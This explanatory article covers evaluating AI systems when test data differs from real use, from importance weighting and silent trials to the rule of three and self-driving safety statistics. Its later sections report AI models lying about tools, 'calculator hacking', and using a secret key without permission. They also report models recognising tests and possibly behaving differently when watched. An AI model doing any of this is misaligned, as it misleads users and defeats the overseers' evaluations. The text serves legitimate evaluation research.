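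A developer can also get different estimates of the error from the same unlabelled data, depending on what they assume. Suppose the influenza program, with its evenly divided source pool, looks only for a fever, which 80% of influenza patients and 5% of cold patients have. In use, 65% of patients have a fever.

One explanation is that influenza has become more common while its symptoms are unchanged. In that case 80% of the patients have influenza, as in the earlier epidemic, and the error is 17%. Another explanation is that the clinic now sends more feverish patients to the program, whichever illness they have. At the source, the program is wrong about 5.9% of patients with a fever and 17.4% of those without, so when 65% of patients have a fever, the error is 9.9%. Which error rate is correct depends on how patients reach the program, and that can't be determined from the temperatures alone.

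Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case without assumptions about the model or the kind of shift.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Garg and colleagues nevertheless developed a method that often works. Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the labelled examples from the source. The developer finds the score that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of those examples, perhaps 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 75% of the unlabelled inputs from the place of use, the method predicts 75% accuracy there. In the team's tests on images and text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

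The method assumes that a model becomes less confident when it makes more mistakes. That assumption fails in the invented chest scan example, where Model A used only the mark in the corner. Model A would be as confident at the clinic as at the original hospital, so its predicted accuracy would stay at about 95% while its real accuracy was 50%.

Other methods measure how often separately trained models agree, or how often a model changes its answer when the developer slightly alters the input. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's performance from summaries of how it behaves on its training data and on the unlabelled data.

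In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched their order by real accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7, which happened in just over a third of cases.

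| Kind of shift | Dataset | Average correlation | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blur, noise and similar damage | CIFAR-10-C | 0.75 | 9 of 10 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | Camelyon17 | 0.19 | 2 of 10 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | TerraInc | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| Waterbirds on land backgrounds | Waterbirds | 0.06 | 1 of 10 |
| Men with blond hair | CelebA | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
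| Ill women in chest X-rays | CheXpert | −0.25 | 1 of 10 |

Artificial damage was also the most common test of such methods in earlier research, which helps explain why they looked so promising. Natural changes were generally harder, but nine methods worked on photographs with new backgrounds, perhaps because the relation between image and answer had changed little.

The last three rows of the table involve groups for which a spurious cue gives the wrong answer. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Garg and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.39 on CelebA and 0.05 on CheXpert. On CheXpert, six of the ten methods tended to rank worse models higher. When Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods to ordinary object categories without such a cue, the average correlations were between 0.64 and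 0.79, so the cue seems to matter more than the size of the group.

Even a high rank correlation would not guarantee a correct estimate, since a method can rank every model correctly and still overstate every accuracy. A predicted drop in accuracy is a good reason to collect labels from the place of use. If the model may be using a spurious cue, a prediction of no drop is only weak evidence that accuracy will hold there.

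### Importance weighting

When the mismatch is in how often known conditions occur, the developer can often correct the score by giving each test example a weight. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, trace this method, called importance weighting, to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. With p for the frequencies at the source and q for those in use, as before, the weight of input x is

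w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

and the corrected error is

(1/n) × sum over test examples of w(x) × L(x, y)

where L is again the loss. The method requires that an input has the same chance of each answer in both places, and that every kind of input found in use can also occur at the source.

Suppose the pedestrian detector is right about 98% of the 900 day images and 80% of the 100 night images. The plain average is 96.2%. If half of the images in use are night images, the weights are

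day: 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556

night: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

The weighted number of correct answers is 0.556 × 882 + 5 × 80 = 890, so the corrected accuracy is 89%.

Weighting can also change which model looks best. A second detector that gets 95% of the day images and 88% of the night images right has a lower plain average than the first, 94.3%, but a higher corrected accuracy, 91.5%. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version of cross-validation that applies the same weights when choosing between models during development.

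The cost is precision. The corrected accuracy depends heavily on the 100 night images. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In this example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²), or about 360, so the 1,000 images carry roughly as much information as 360 drawn at random from the place of use.

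Even a sample size of 360 is somewhat optimistic, because the formula uses only the weights, and night images also have more varied results since the detector is often wrong about them. The 95% interval for the plain average is about 1.2 points either way. For the corrected accuracy, a sample of 360 would give about 3.2 points, but calculating the day and night errors separately gives 3.9. Adding 400 labelled night images would reduce that to about 1.8 points, while adding thousands of day images would hardly change it.

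The effective sample size falls quickly as the number of mismatched conditions grows. If two more conditions were as badly mismatched as the light, and all three were independent, the 1,000 images would have an effective sample size of about 47. One compromise is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the trade-off for training models, where a higher power corrects more of the shift but increases the variance caused by large weights. In the day-night example, a power of one half gives an effective sample size of 800 and an accuracy of 93.5%. This estimate is more precise, but it applies to a place where a quarter of the images are night images, not to the place of use.

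### Weights for unrecorded conditions

If nobody recorded the conditions, the classifier that tells the two sets apart can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of inputs from each set and estimates a probability c that an input came from the place of use, that input's weight is c / (1 − c). For a night image in the example, c is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.833, which gives a weight of 5, as before.

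Reweighting often fails with images. If the new camera leaves a recognisable trace, the classifier can identify the source of every image with near certainty. Nearly all the weights then fall close to zero, and a few unusual images determine the result. This can happen even if the trace has no effect on the detector.

Chen and colleagues weight the data only on features that people have reason to think matter. For a program that judges whether a review is favourable, a developer might write a simple rule that checks whether the review contains the word "not". The method compares how often such features occur in each set and ignores everything else. When the rules fully captured the shift, its estimation error was as little as a third of that of standard weighting methods. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) similarly finds that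 selecting fewer features can increase the effective sample size.

Leaving out features is also risky. If the night images in the test set show lit streets and most of those in use show unlit ones, weighting on day and night alone treats them as the same. If the detector were right on only 60% of the night images in use, its real accuracy would be 79%, not 89%. The developer can check this by labelling a small random sample of night images from the place of use.

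### Missing conditions and wrong labels

Reweighting can't account for conditions that the test set lacks. Suppose 20% of the images in use show snow, the other 80% are split evenly between day and night, and the test set has no snow images. The weight for snow would be 0.2 divided by zero, which is undefined. The detector's accuracy on the other 80% is 89%, so its overall accuracy could be from 71%, if it gets every snow image wrong, to 91%, if it gets them all right.

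The weights should average 1, so any other average is a warning sign. Here the weight is 0.4 / 0.9 for a day image and 0.4 / 0.1 for a night image, and the average over the test set is 0.8, so 20% of the images in use are unaccounted for. But developers often rescale weights to average 1 to make the result more stable. This removes the warning sign, and the corrected accuracy comes out at 89% again.

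Weighting also doesn't correct wrong labels, because a weight multiplies whatever result the test recorded. Suppose the labellers overlooked a pedestrian in ten of the night images and the detector missed the same ten people. The test counts the detector's results on all ten images as correct, although its real accuracy on night images is 70%. These labelling errors raise the plain average by one point, but they raise the weighted average by five, from 84% to 89%. A developer who plans to weight some images heavily should therefore check their labels first.

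## Collecting test data from real use

Weighting the examples in a test set can't add situations the set lacks or correct its labels. A developer needs different data to fix those problems. The options range from splitting the existing pool in a new way to sampling the system's actual use. Options closer to actual use make the test data more independent of the training data, but they usually cost more.

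### New splits and outside data

The easiest option is to change how the pool is split. Splitting by patient prevents one kind of leakage, but the training and test sets still share hospitals, scanners and labellers.

Training on earlier cases and testing on later ones is closer to real use, because a deployed system is always used on cases newer than its training data. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around surgery. In two studies of combined complications, performance dropped substantially when the models were tested on later patients from the same institutions.

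If the pool comes from several sites, the developer can split it by site. With five hospitals, this means training on four, testing on the fifth and repeating until each hospital has been the test set once. This needs no new data and shows how much results vary between hospitals. A random split loses this benefit because it mixes patients from all the hospitals in both the training and test sets. But even with a split by site, hospitals that contribute to one project often follow the same protocol and define the disease in the same way. Lee and colleagues therefore don't count a national registry as external validation, however many hospitals report to it.

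An external test set shares fewer biases with the training set, but it takes more work. Someone has to negotiate access, convert file formats and check that the labels mean the same thing in both sets. This may explain why only nine of the 59 publications had tested a model at another institution. As with any test set, it makes sense to keep some of the outside data unopened until the end.

### Why one outside site is a sample of one

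A test at one outside hospital, even with thousands of patients, gives little information about a model's error rate at other hospitals. Suppose the error rate averages 10% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between them. A test on 1,000 patients at one hospital measures that hospital's error rate to within about 2 points, and a test on 100,000 patients measures it to within 0.2. But the error rates at two hospitals picked at random would typically differ by 5.7 points (4 × √2), regardless of how many patients are tested.

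If the developer tests n patients in total, spread evenly over k randomly chosen hospitals, the uncertainty about the average error e is roughly

standard error = √(τ² / k + e × (1 − e) / n)

where τ is the standard deviation between hospitals. With 1,000 patients from one hospital, the standard error is 4.1 points. With 200 patients from each of five hospitals, it is 2.0 points for the same amount of labelling. A single hospital also gives no way to estimate τ, so the developer can't even tell how uncertain the result is. The formula is optimistic in practice, since the hospitals that agree to share data are seldom a random selection. They tend to have good records and an interest in research.

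*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bennett, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports growing calls to test models at each clinical site before use there and to keep checking them afterwards. A local sample can show how a model performs at that hospital, rather than at hospitals in general. The result may also lead to changes in the model. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tool developed in one locality may need recalibration elsewhere, which means adjusting its predicted risks to match local rates.

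### Silent trials and samples of live use

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases at the place of use, but nobody sees its answers and they affect nothing. The developer stores the answers and compares them with the diagnoses or outcomes that arrive later.

A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on archived data miss. An archive might list a blood test under the time when the nurse took the sample, although the result reached the hospital's computer four hours later. A model tested on the archive would then have the result four hours earlier than it would in a silent trial. A silent trial also includes the blurred images and unusual patients that might have been removed from an archive. The main drawbacks are the work of connecting the system to the hospital's computers and labelling the cases, and the wait for enough cases. If 100 patients arrive each day and 2% have the disease,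 it takes 25 days to see 50 patients with it.

A silent trial can't show how people respond to the system. Si and colleagues point out that predictive tools can change which patients doctors refer, which tests they order and how patients behave, so the mix of cases may change once people can see the system's answers. The limitation is worse for systems that act. If a car's software would have braked but the human driver didn't, the recording shows what happened after the driver's choice, but not what would have happened after braking.

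The most independent option is to draw a random sample from the cases the system handles in live use and have people label them. The tester controls the selection, so the usual confidence interval is justified for the period sampled. But by then any failures are already affecting people. The system can also distort the result by changing what happens to people. Suppose it correctly warns that 100 patients are at high risk, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. The records show that only 20 of the 100 patients deteriorated, so the warnings look much less accurate than they were.

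A live sample also reflects who was using the system at the time, and early users often differ from later ones. They may be enthusiasts, or staff at a hospital that volunteered. Suppose a chatbot makes mistakes in 3% of conversations with experienced users and 9% of those with newcomers. If 70% of the early conversations are with experienced users, the overall error rate is 4.8%. If that share later falls to 20%, the error rate rises to 7.8%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. People also learn what a system is good at and start using it for new tasks, which an early sample won't include.

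### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A company that already runs a chatbot can get something close to a live sample before it releases the next version. OpenAI published such a method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
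2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count how many replies show each known kind. The share is the forecast for the released model.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The graders that did the counting were copies of GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions for each category. The team tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern deception, such as inventing search results. The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

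These conversations cover only some of the ways people use OpenAI's models. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and any conversations from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI's API. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore of little use for predicting, for example, how a model handles a company's uploaded contracts.

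Within that traffic, the simulation was good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. The team compared it with OpenAI's usual test prompts, which are chosen adversarially from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, across nine categories of forbidden content and three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those cases and the test prompts in 7. Three of the test prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the prompts predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the test prompts in 16. All three releases had already happened when the team made the forecasts used in this comparison. GPT-5.4 comes closest to a real forecast, because the team fixed its predictions before looking at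 the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecast rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The forecasts were about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5, calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4. In a preregistered test, the team also found no overall gain over assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66).

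A few of the categories show how mixed the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
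| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. It also forecast that invented facts would halve, but they became more common. The registered test gives common behaviours more weight, so these two results nearly cancelled out.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. It was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is of limited use to developers, who can see the forecasts before release but can't know which categories will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of those cases the rate then moved in the forecast direction.

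The simulation was better at predicting the direction of change because the team compared simulations of the new and old models, which cancels errors common to both. For example, harassment fell from 70.4 to 56.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The simulated rates were only about half as high, but they also fell, from 34.2 to 29.2.

The team is unusually open about its own forecasting. It registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulator. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, but the new forecasts were made after the release. The original forecasts did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, either.

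A forecast that matches the outcome also doesn't prove that the counts are right, since the same graders produced both. If they overlook a subtle kind of deception, they will overlook it both before and after release. Only an independent check of the graders would reveal this shared bias, which training and test labels can also have.

### Unfaithful environments and changed prompts

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release inside the simulator. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then

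forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay rate) × (replay rate / real rate)

The ratio of the forecast to the replay rate measures the effect of changed prompts, because both come from the same model in the same simulator. The ratio of the replay rate to the real rate measures how far the simulator departs from the real service, because both come from the same model and the same population of conversations.

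The largest errors came mainly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the simulator's errors arose mainly because they ran the model through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. So a test with entirely typical inputs can still mislead if the system's tools or settings differ from those in use.

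Tools are a harder problem for coding agents, which may run hundreds of commands in one task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A separate model saw a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. With the basic setup, it wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator also had the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

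Changed prompts mattered less in these releases, but they may matter more in others. Within a single release, misbehaviour rates varied from week to week, and for the median category this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so the variation may not have come only from users. Still, a forecast that holds in one fortnight may not hold later, and the team checked GPT-5.4 only from day 7 to day 21 after its release. Old conversations also lack requests that people make only after a model gains a new ability.

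The number of conversations limits what the method can find. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The limit for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour was higher, about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, about 20 cases should appear in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and the team assumed its search would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. It would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. Forecasting much rarer behaviour requires other methods.

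### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of the conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

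For the three most recent models, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. This is better than one might expect, since the conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. But the behaviours differ in frequency by up to four orders of magnitude, so a method can distinguish common behaviours from rare ones and still estimate individual rates poorly. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11. Williams and colleagues report that WildChat data identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

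For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, they report estimation errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 that the same post gives for the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The 37 probably comes from a different way of averaging, in which a few extreme cases dominate. It is plausible that WildChat does worse here, since its short chats contain little of the work that agents do.

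WildChat can also be used to compare models from different companies, which can't share private conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 conversations and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, a tool that generates artificial high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. This may be because ordinary chats show how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, so for now the agreement with Petri is weak evidence that ordinary chats can stand in for dangerous situations.

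### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes detect from its input that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. Suppose a model reveals private data in one in 1,000 of the conversations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it detects 99% of test conversations and misclassifies 5% of real ones as tests, it will reveal private data in 0.001% of test conversations and 0.095% of real ones, a rate 95 times as high. Even if the test's topics match real use perfectly, the test is unrepresentative, because conversations that look like tests are far more common in it than in real use, and the model behaves differently in them.

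Conventional tests are very easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests, apparently because of obvious signs like exam-style questions, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This strongly supports replaying real conversations, though spotting a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 27% of a set of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

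Later models mention being tested more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The card reports 34 serious misaligned actions by Astra, such as using a secret key without permission, and 73 by Sol. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it could come from Astra recognising the simulation more often.

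OpenAI checked this by excluding tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also notes that several models produced the original traffic, so the 0.76% isn't a direct comparison. OpenAI puts more weight on a realism test in which a judge took the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. That is fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the judge was Sol, and Astra may detect signs that Sol misses.

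The exclusion also works only if the model writes down what it has noticed. The news outlet Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true recognition rate may be higher than measured. Researchers can look for unwritten recognition in a model's internal activity. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports evidence of it in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural audits.

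Recognition was most frequent in tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that looked for deception and sabotage in Astra. Mentions of being tested appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the very high setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

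A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake, the tests overstate the danger. The institute was still investigating this when the card appeared.

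*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarises the model's system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed even more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A developer can at least measure how often a model mentions being tested, both in the test and in a sample of the model's live use. If the rates differ widely, a low rate of misbehaviour in the test is weak evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

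## Why a representative sample can miss rare critical cases

Suppose a developer has solved every problem described so far, so the test cases are a random sample of real use, the labels are correct, and the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Source error is then zero, and only sampling error remains. A few thousand cases are usually enough to measure common mistakes, but they may include no rare critical cases.

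### The chance of seeing no failures

If an event has probability p in each use, and uses are independent, the chance that it never happens in n uses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Imagine a situation that arises once in 10,000 uses, and in which a system fails half the time. In a representative test of 10,000 uses, there is a 37% chance that the situation never arises. The failures happen once in 20,000 uses, so the chance of seeing none of them is

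0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

In about 61% of such tests, the developer sees no failure of this kind. On average, these failures lower the measured accuracy by 0.005 percentage points. If the system also makes ordinary mistakes in 2% of uses, the 95% interval for its error rate extends about 0.27 points either way, more than fifty times the drop in accuracy from the rare failures. A developer who looks only at the score would therefore overlook the problem even if the test included a failure.

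The formula overestimates the chance that a test set includes a rare situation when such situations come in clusters. Suppose the situation arises only during a kind of storm that happens on one day in 100, and affects one use in 100 on those days. It still arises once in 10,000 uses overall. But if the developer collects the 10,000 test cases on 20 random days, there is an 82% chance that none of those days has a storm. Collecting cases on more days would help more than collecting more cases on the same 20 days.

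### The rule of three

After a test with no failures, the developer can ask how high the failure rate might still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test of 10,000 uses with no failures gives an upper limit of 3 failures in 10,000, or 30,000 failures if people then use the system 100 million times. The system in the example would have about 5,000 failures and a perfect system would have none, but the developer can't tell from the test which of these figures is closest to the truth.

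As with any confidence interval, the 95% is not the chance that this particular system's true rate is below the limit. The 3 in 3/n comes from putting the whole 5% on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval mentioned earlier leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is about 3.7/n.

Each failure in the test raises the limit, so the developer needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

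| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Uses needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 78,000 |

A system that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the requirement allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 uses without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would need to be about 28 times lower than the requirement allows. If the developer fixes a failure, the changed system needs a fresh sample, because the developer had already seen the old cases when making the fix.

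Even very low rates matter when a system has many users. OpenAI's deployment simulation could measure behaviours as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 500 times in 100 million messages.

### Why average accuracy hides harm

An accuracy score counts every mistake equally. To take severity into account, the tester can multiply each loss by a cost c(x, y), which measures the harm that the mistake does:

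expected harm per use = sum over all pairs of q(x, y) × L(x, y) × c(x, y)

Suppose an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and a failure in the rare situation does 10,000. System A, from the example, makes ordinary mistakes in 2% of uses. System B makes them in 3% of uses but never fails in the rare situation.

| Per 10,000 uses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 200 | 300 |
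| Critical failures | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 97% |
| Expected harm | 5,200 | 300 |

A is more accurate but does 17 times as much harm. Critical failures are only about one in 400 of its mistakes, but they cause 96% of its harm.

Weighting by cost gives the right ranking only if the tester knows how often critical failures happen. In 61% of tests with 10,000 uses, A has no critical failures, so its measured harm is about 200 and it looks better than B. If A has one critical failure, its measured harm is about 10,200, nearly twice the true figure of 5,200. No test of this size can give a result close to the true figure. The tester would need about 2 million uses to see 100 critical failures and get a reasonably stable average.

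Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm, and people disagree about how many broken wrists are as bad as a death. One way to avoid the choice is to report each level of severity separately. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, does this with its crashes. Its most severe category is "serious injury or worse", which includes deaths. If that category excluded deaths, a change that turned serious injuries into deaths would look like an improvement.

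### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers encountered this limit decades ago. A common target for the most dangerous failures in an airliner is fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop and 3,400 years for a hundred.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that statistical testing could not establish the reliability of life-critical software because it would take too long. They also considered a popular remedy, in which separate teams write versions of a program that check each other. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers often find the same problems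 difficult, so their programs may fail together. Showing by experiment that such rare failures are independent would also take an impossible amount of testing.

In the other paper, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much a period of safe operation should change someone's beliefs about a system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) recalls that for the one-in-a-billion target, the limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had. Littlewood and Strigini also found claims of meeting that target implausible given the other evidence people used to justify them.

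A short period of flying without a failure adds little evidence that a system will be reliable over a much longer one. If someone begins with no opinion and treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is t / (t + s). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of getting through the next thousand, and about one chance in a million of getting through the next billion.

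### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a failure in one mile, the reliability is R = 1 − F, and the chance of n miles without a failure is Rⁿ. The confidence gained from n clean miles is then

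C = 1 − Rⁿ

which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 / 100,000,000, n is 275 million miles. This is the rule of three with a mile as the unit. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At a 50% confidence level, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the formula gives 64 million miles, and at 99% it gives 422 million.

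These figures assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two harder tasks, measuring a failure rate to within 20% and showing that a car is safer than human drivers when its true failure rate is 20% lower.

| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
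| To measure the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from how random counts vary. The 95% interval for a count of k events extends about 1.96 × √k either side of the count, so an interval of ±20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars have fewer deaths per mile, so measuring their death rate as precisely takes even more miles. Demonstrating a 5% improvement instead of a 20% one takes 215 billion miles.

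Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, objected on the same mailing list that it was absurd to assume a fleet of 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving one hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Strigini replied that assuming a fleet of that size means assuming that large-scale use has already been allowed, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked whether to allow it. Regulators can see in hindsight that most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but it is hard to tell, before approving a new type, whether it is one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. Strigini is right about the question that Kalra and Paddock asked, but Jones's objection matters once large fleets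 are on the road, as they are now.

### Adding evidence from before the road test

The figure of 275 million miles is based only on evidence from driving. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because developers take many precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it reaches the road. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian approach, starting with the confidence justified by the earlier evidence and working out how much the clean miles add to it.

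In an invented example, engineers are 90% sure before any road test that their car causes at most 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. They want to be 95% sure that it causes no more than the human rate of 1.09. To be cautious, they assume the worst case their belief allows, in which the car's rate is either exactly 0.2 or just above 1.09. At the lower rate, the car would have an 82% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, compared with 34% at the higher rate. Every 100 million miles without a death therefore multiplies the odds that the car is the safer kind by about 2.4.

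| Initial confidence in a rate of 0.2 or less | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence in a rate of 1.09 or less |
|---|---|
| 50% | 331 million |
| 80% | 175 million |
| 90% | 84 million |

With strong earlier evidence, the engineers need less than a third of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If they are only 50% sure, they need more miles under this cautious version than under the original calculation. The result also depends on which rates they still consider possible. If they could rule out rates between 0.2 and 5, so that any unsafe car would have to be very unsafe, 16 million clean miles would be enough to go from 90% to 95% sure.

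The initial 90% is hard to justify. It has to come from design reviews, simulations and component tests, and there is no agreed way to convert these into a percentage. Strigini acknowledges that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence people could justify before it, and that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

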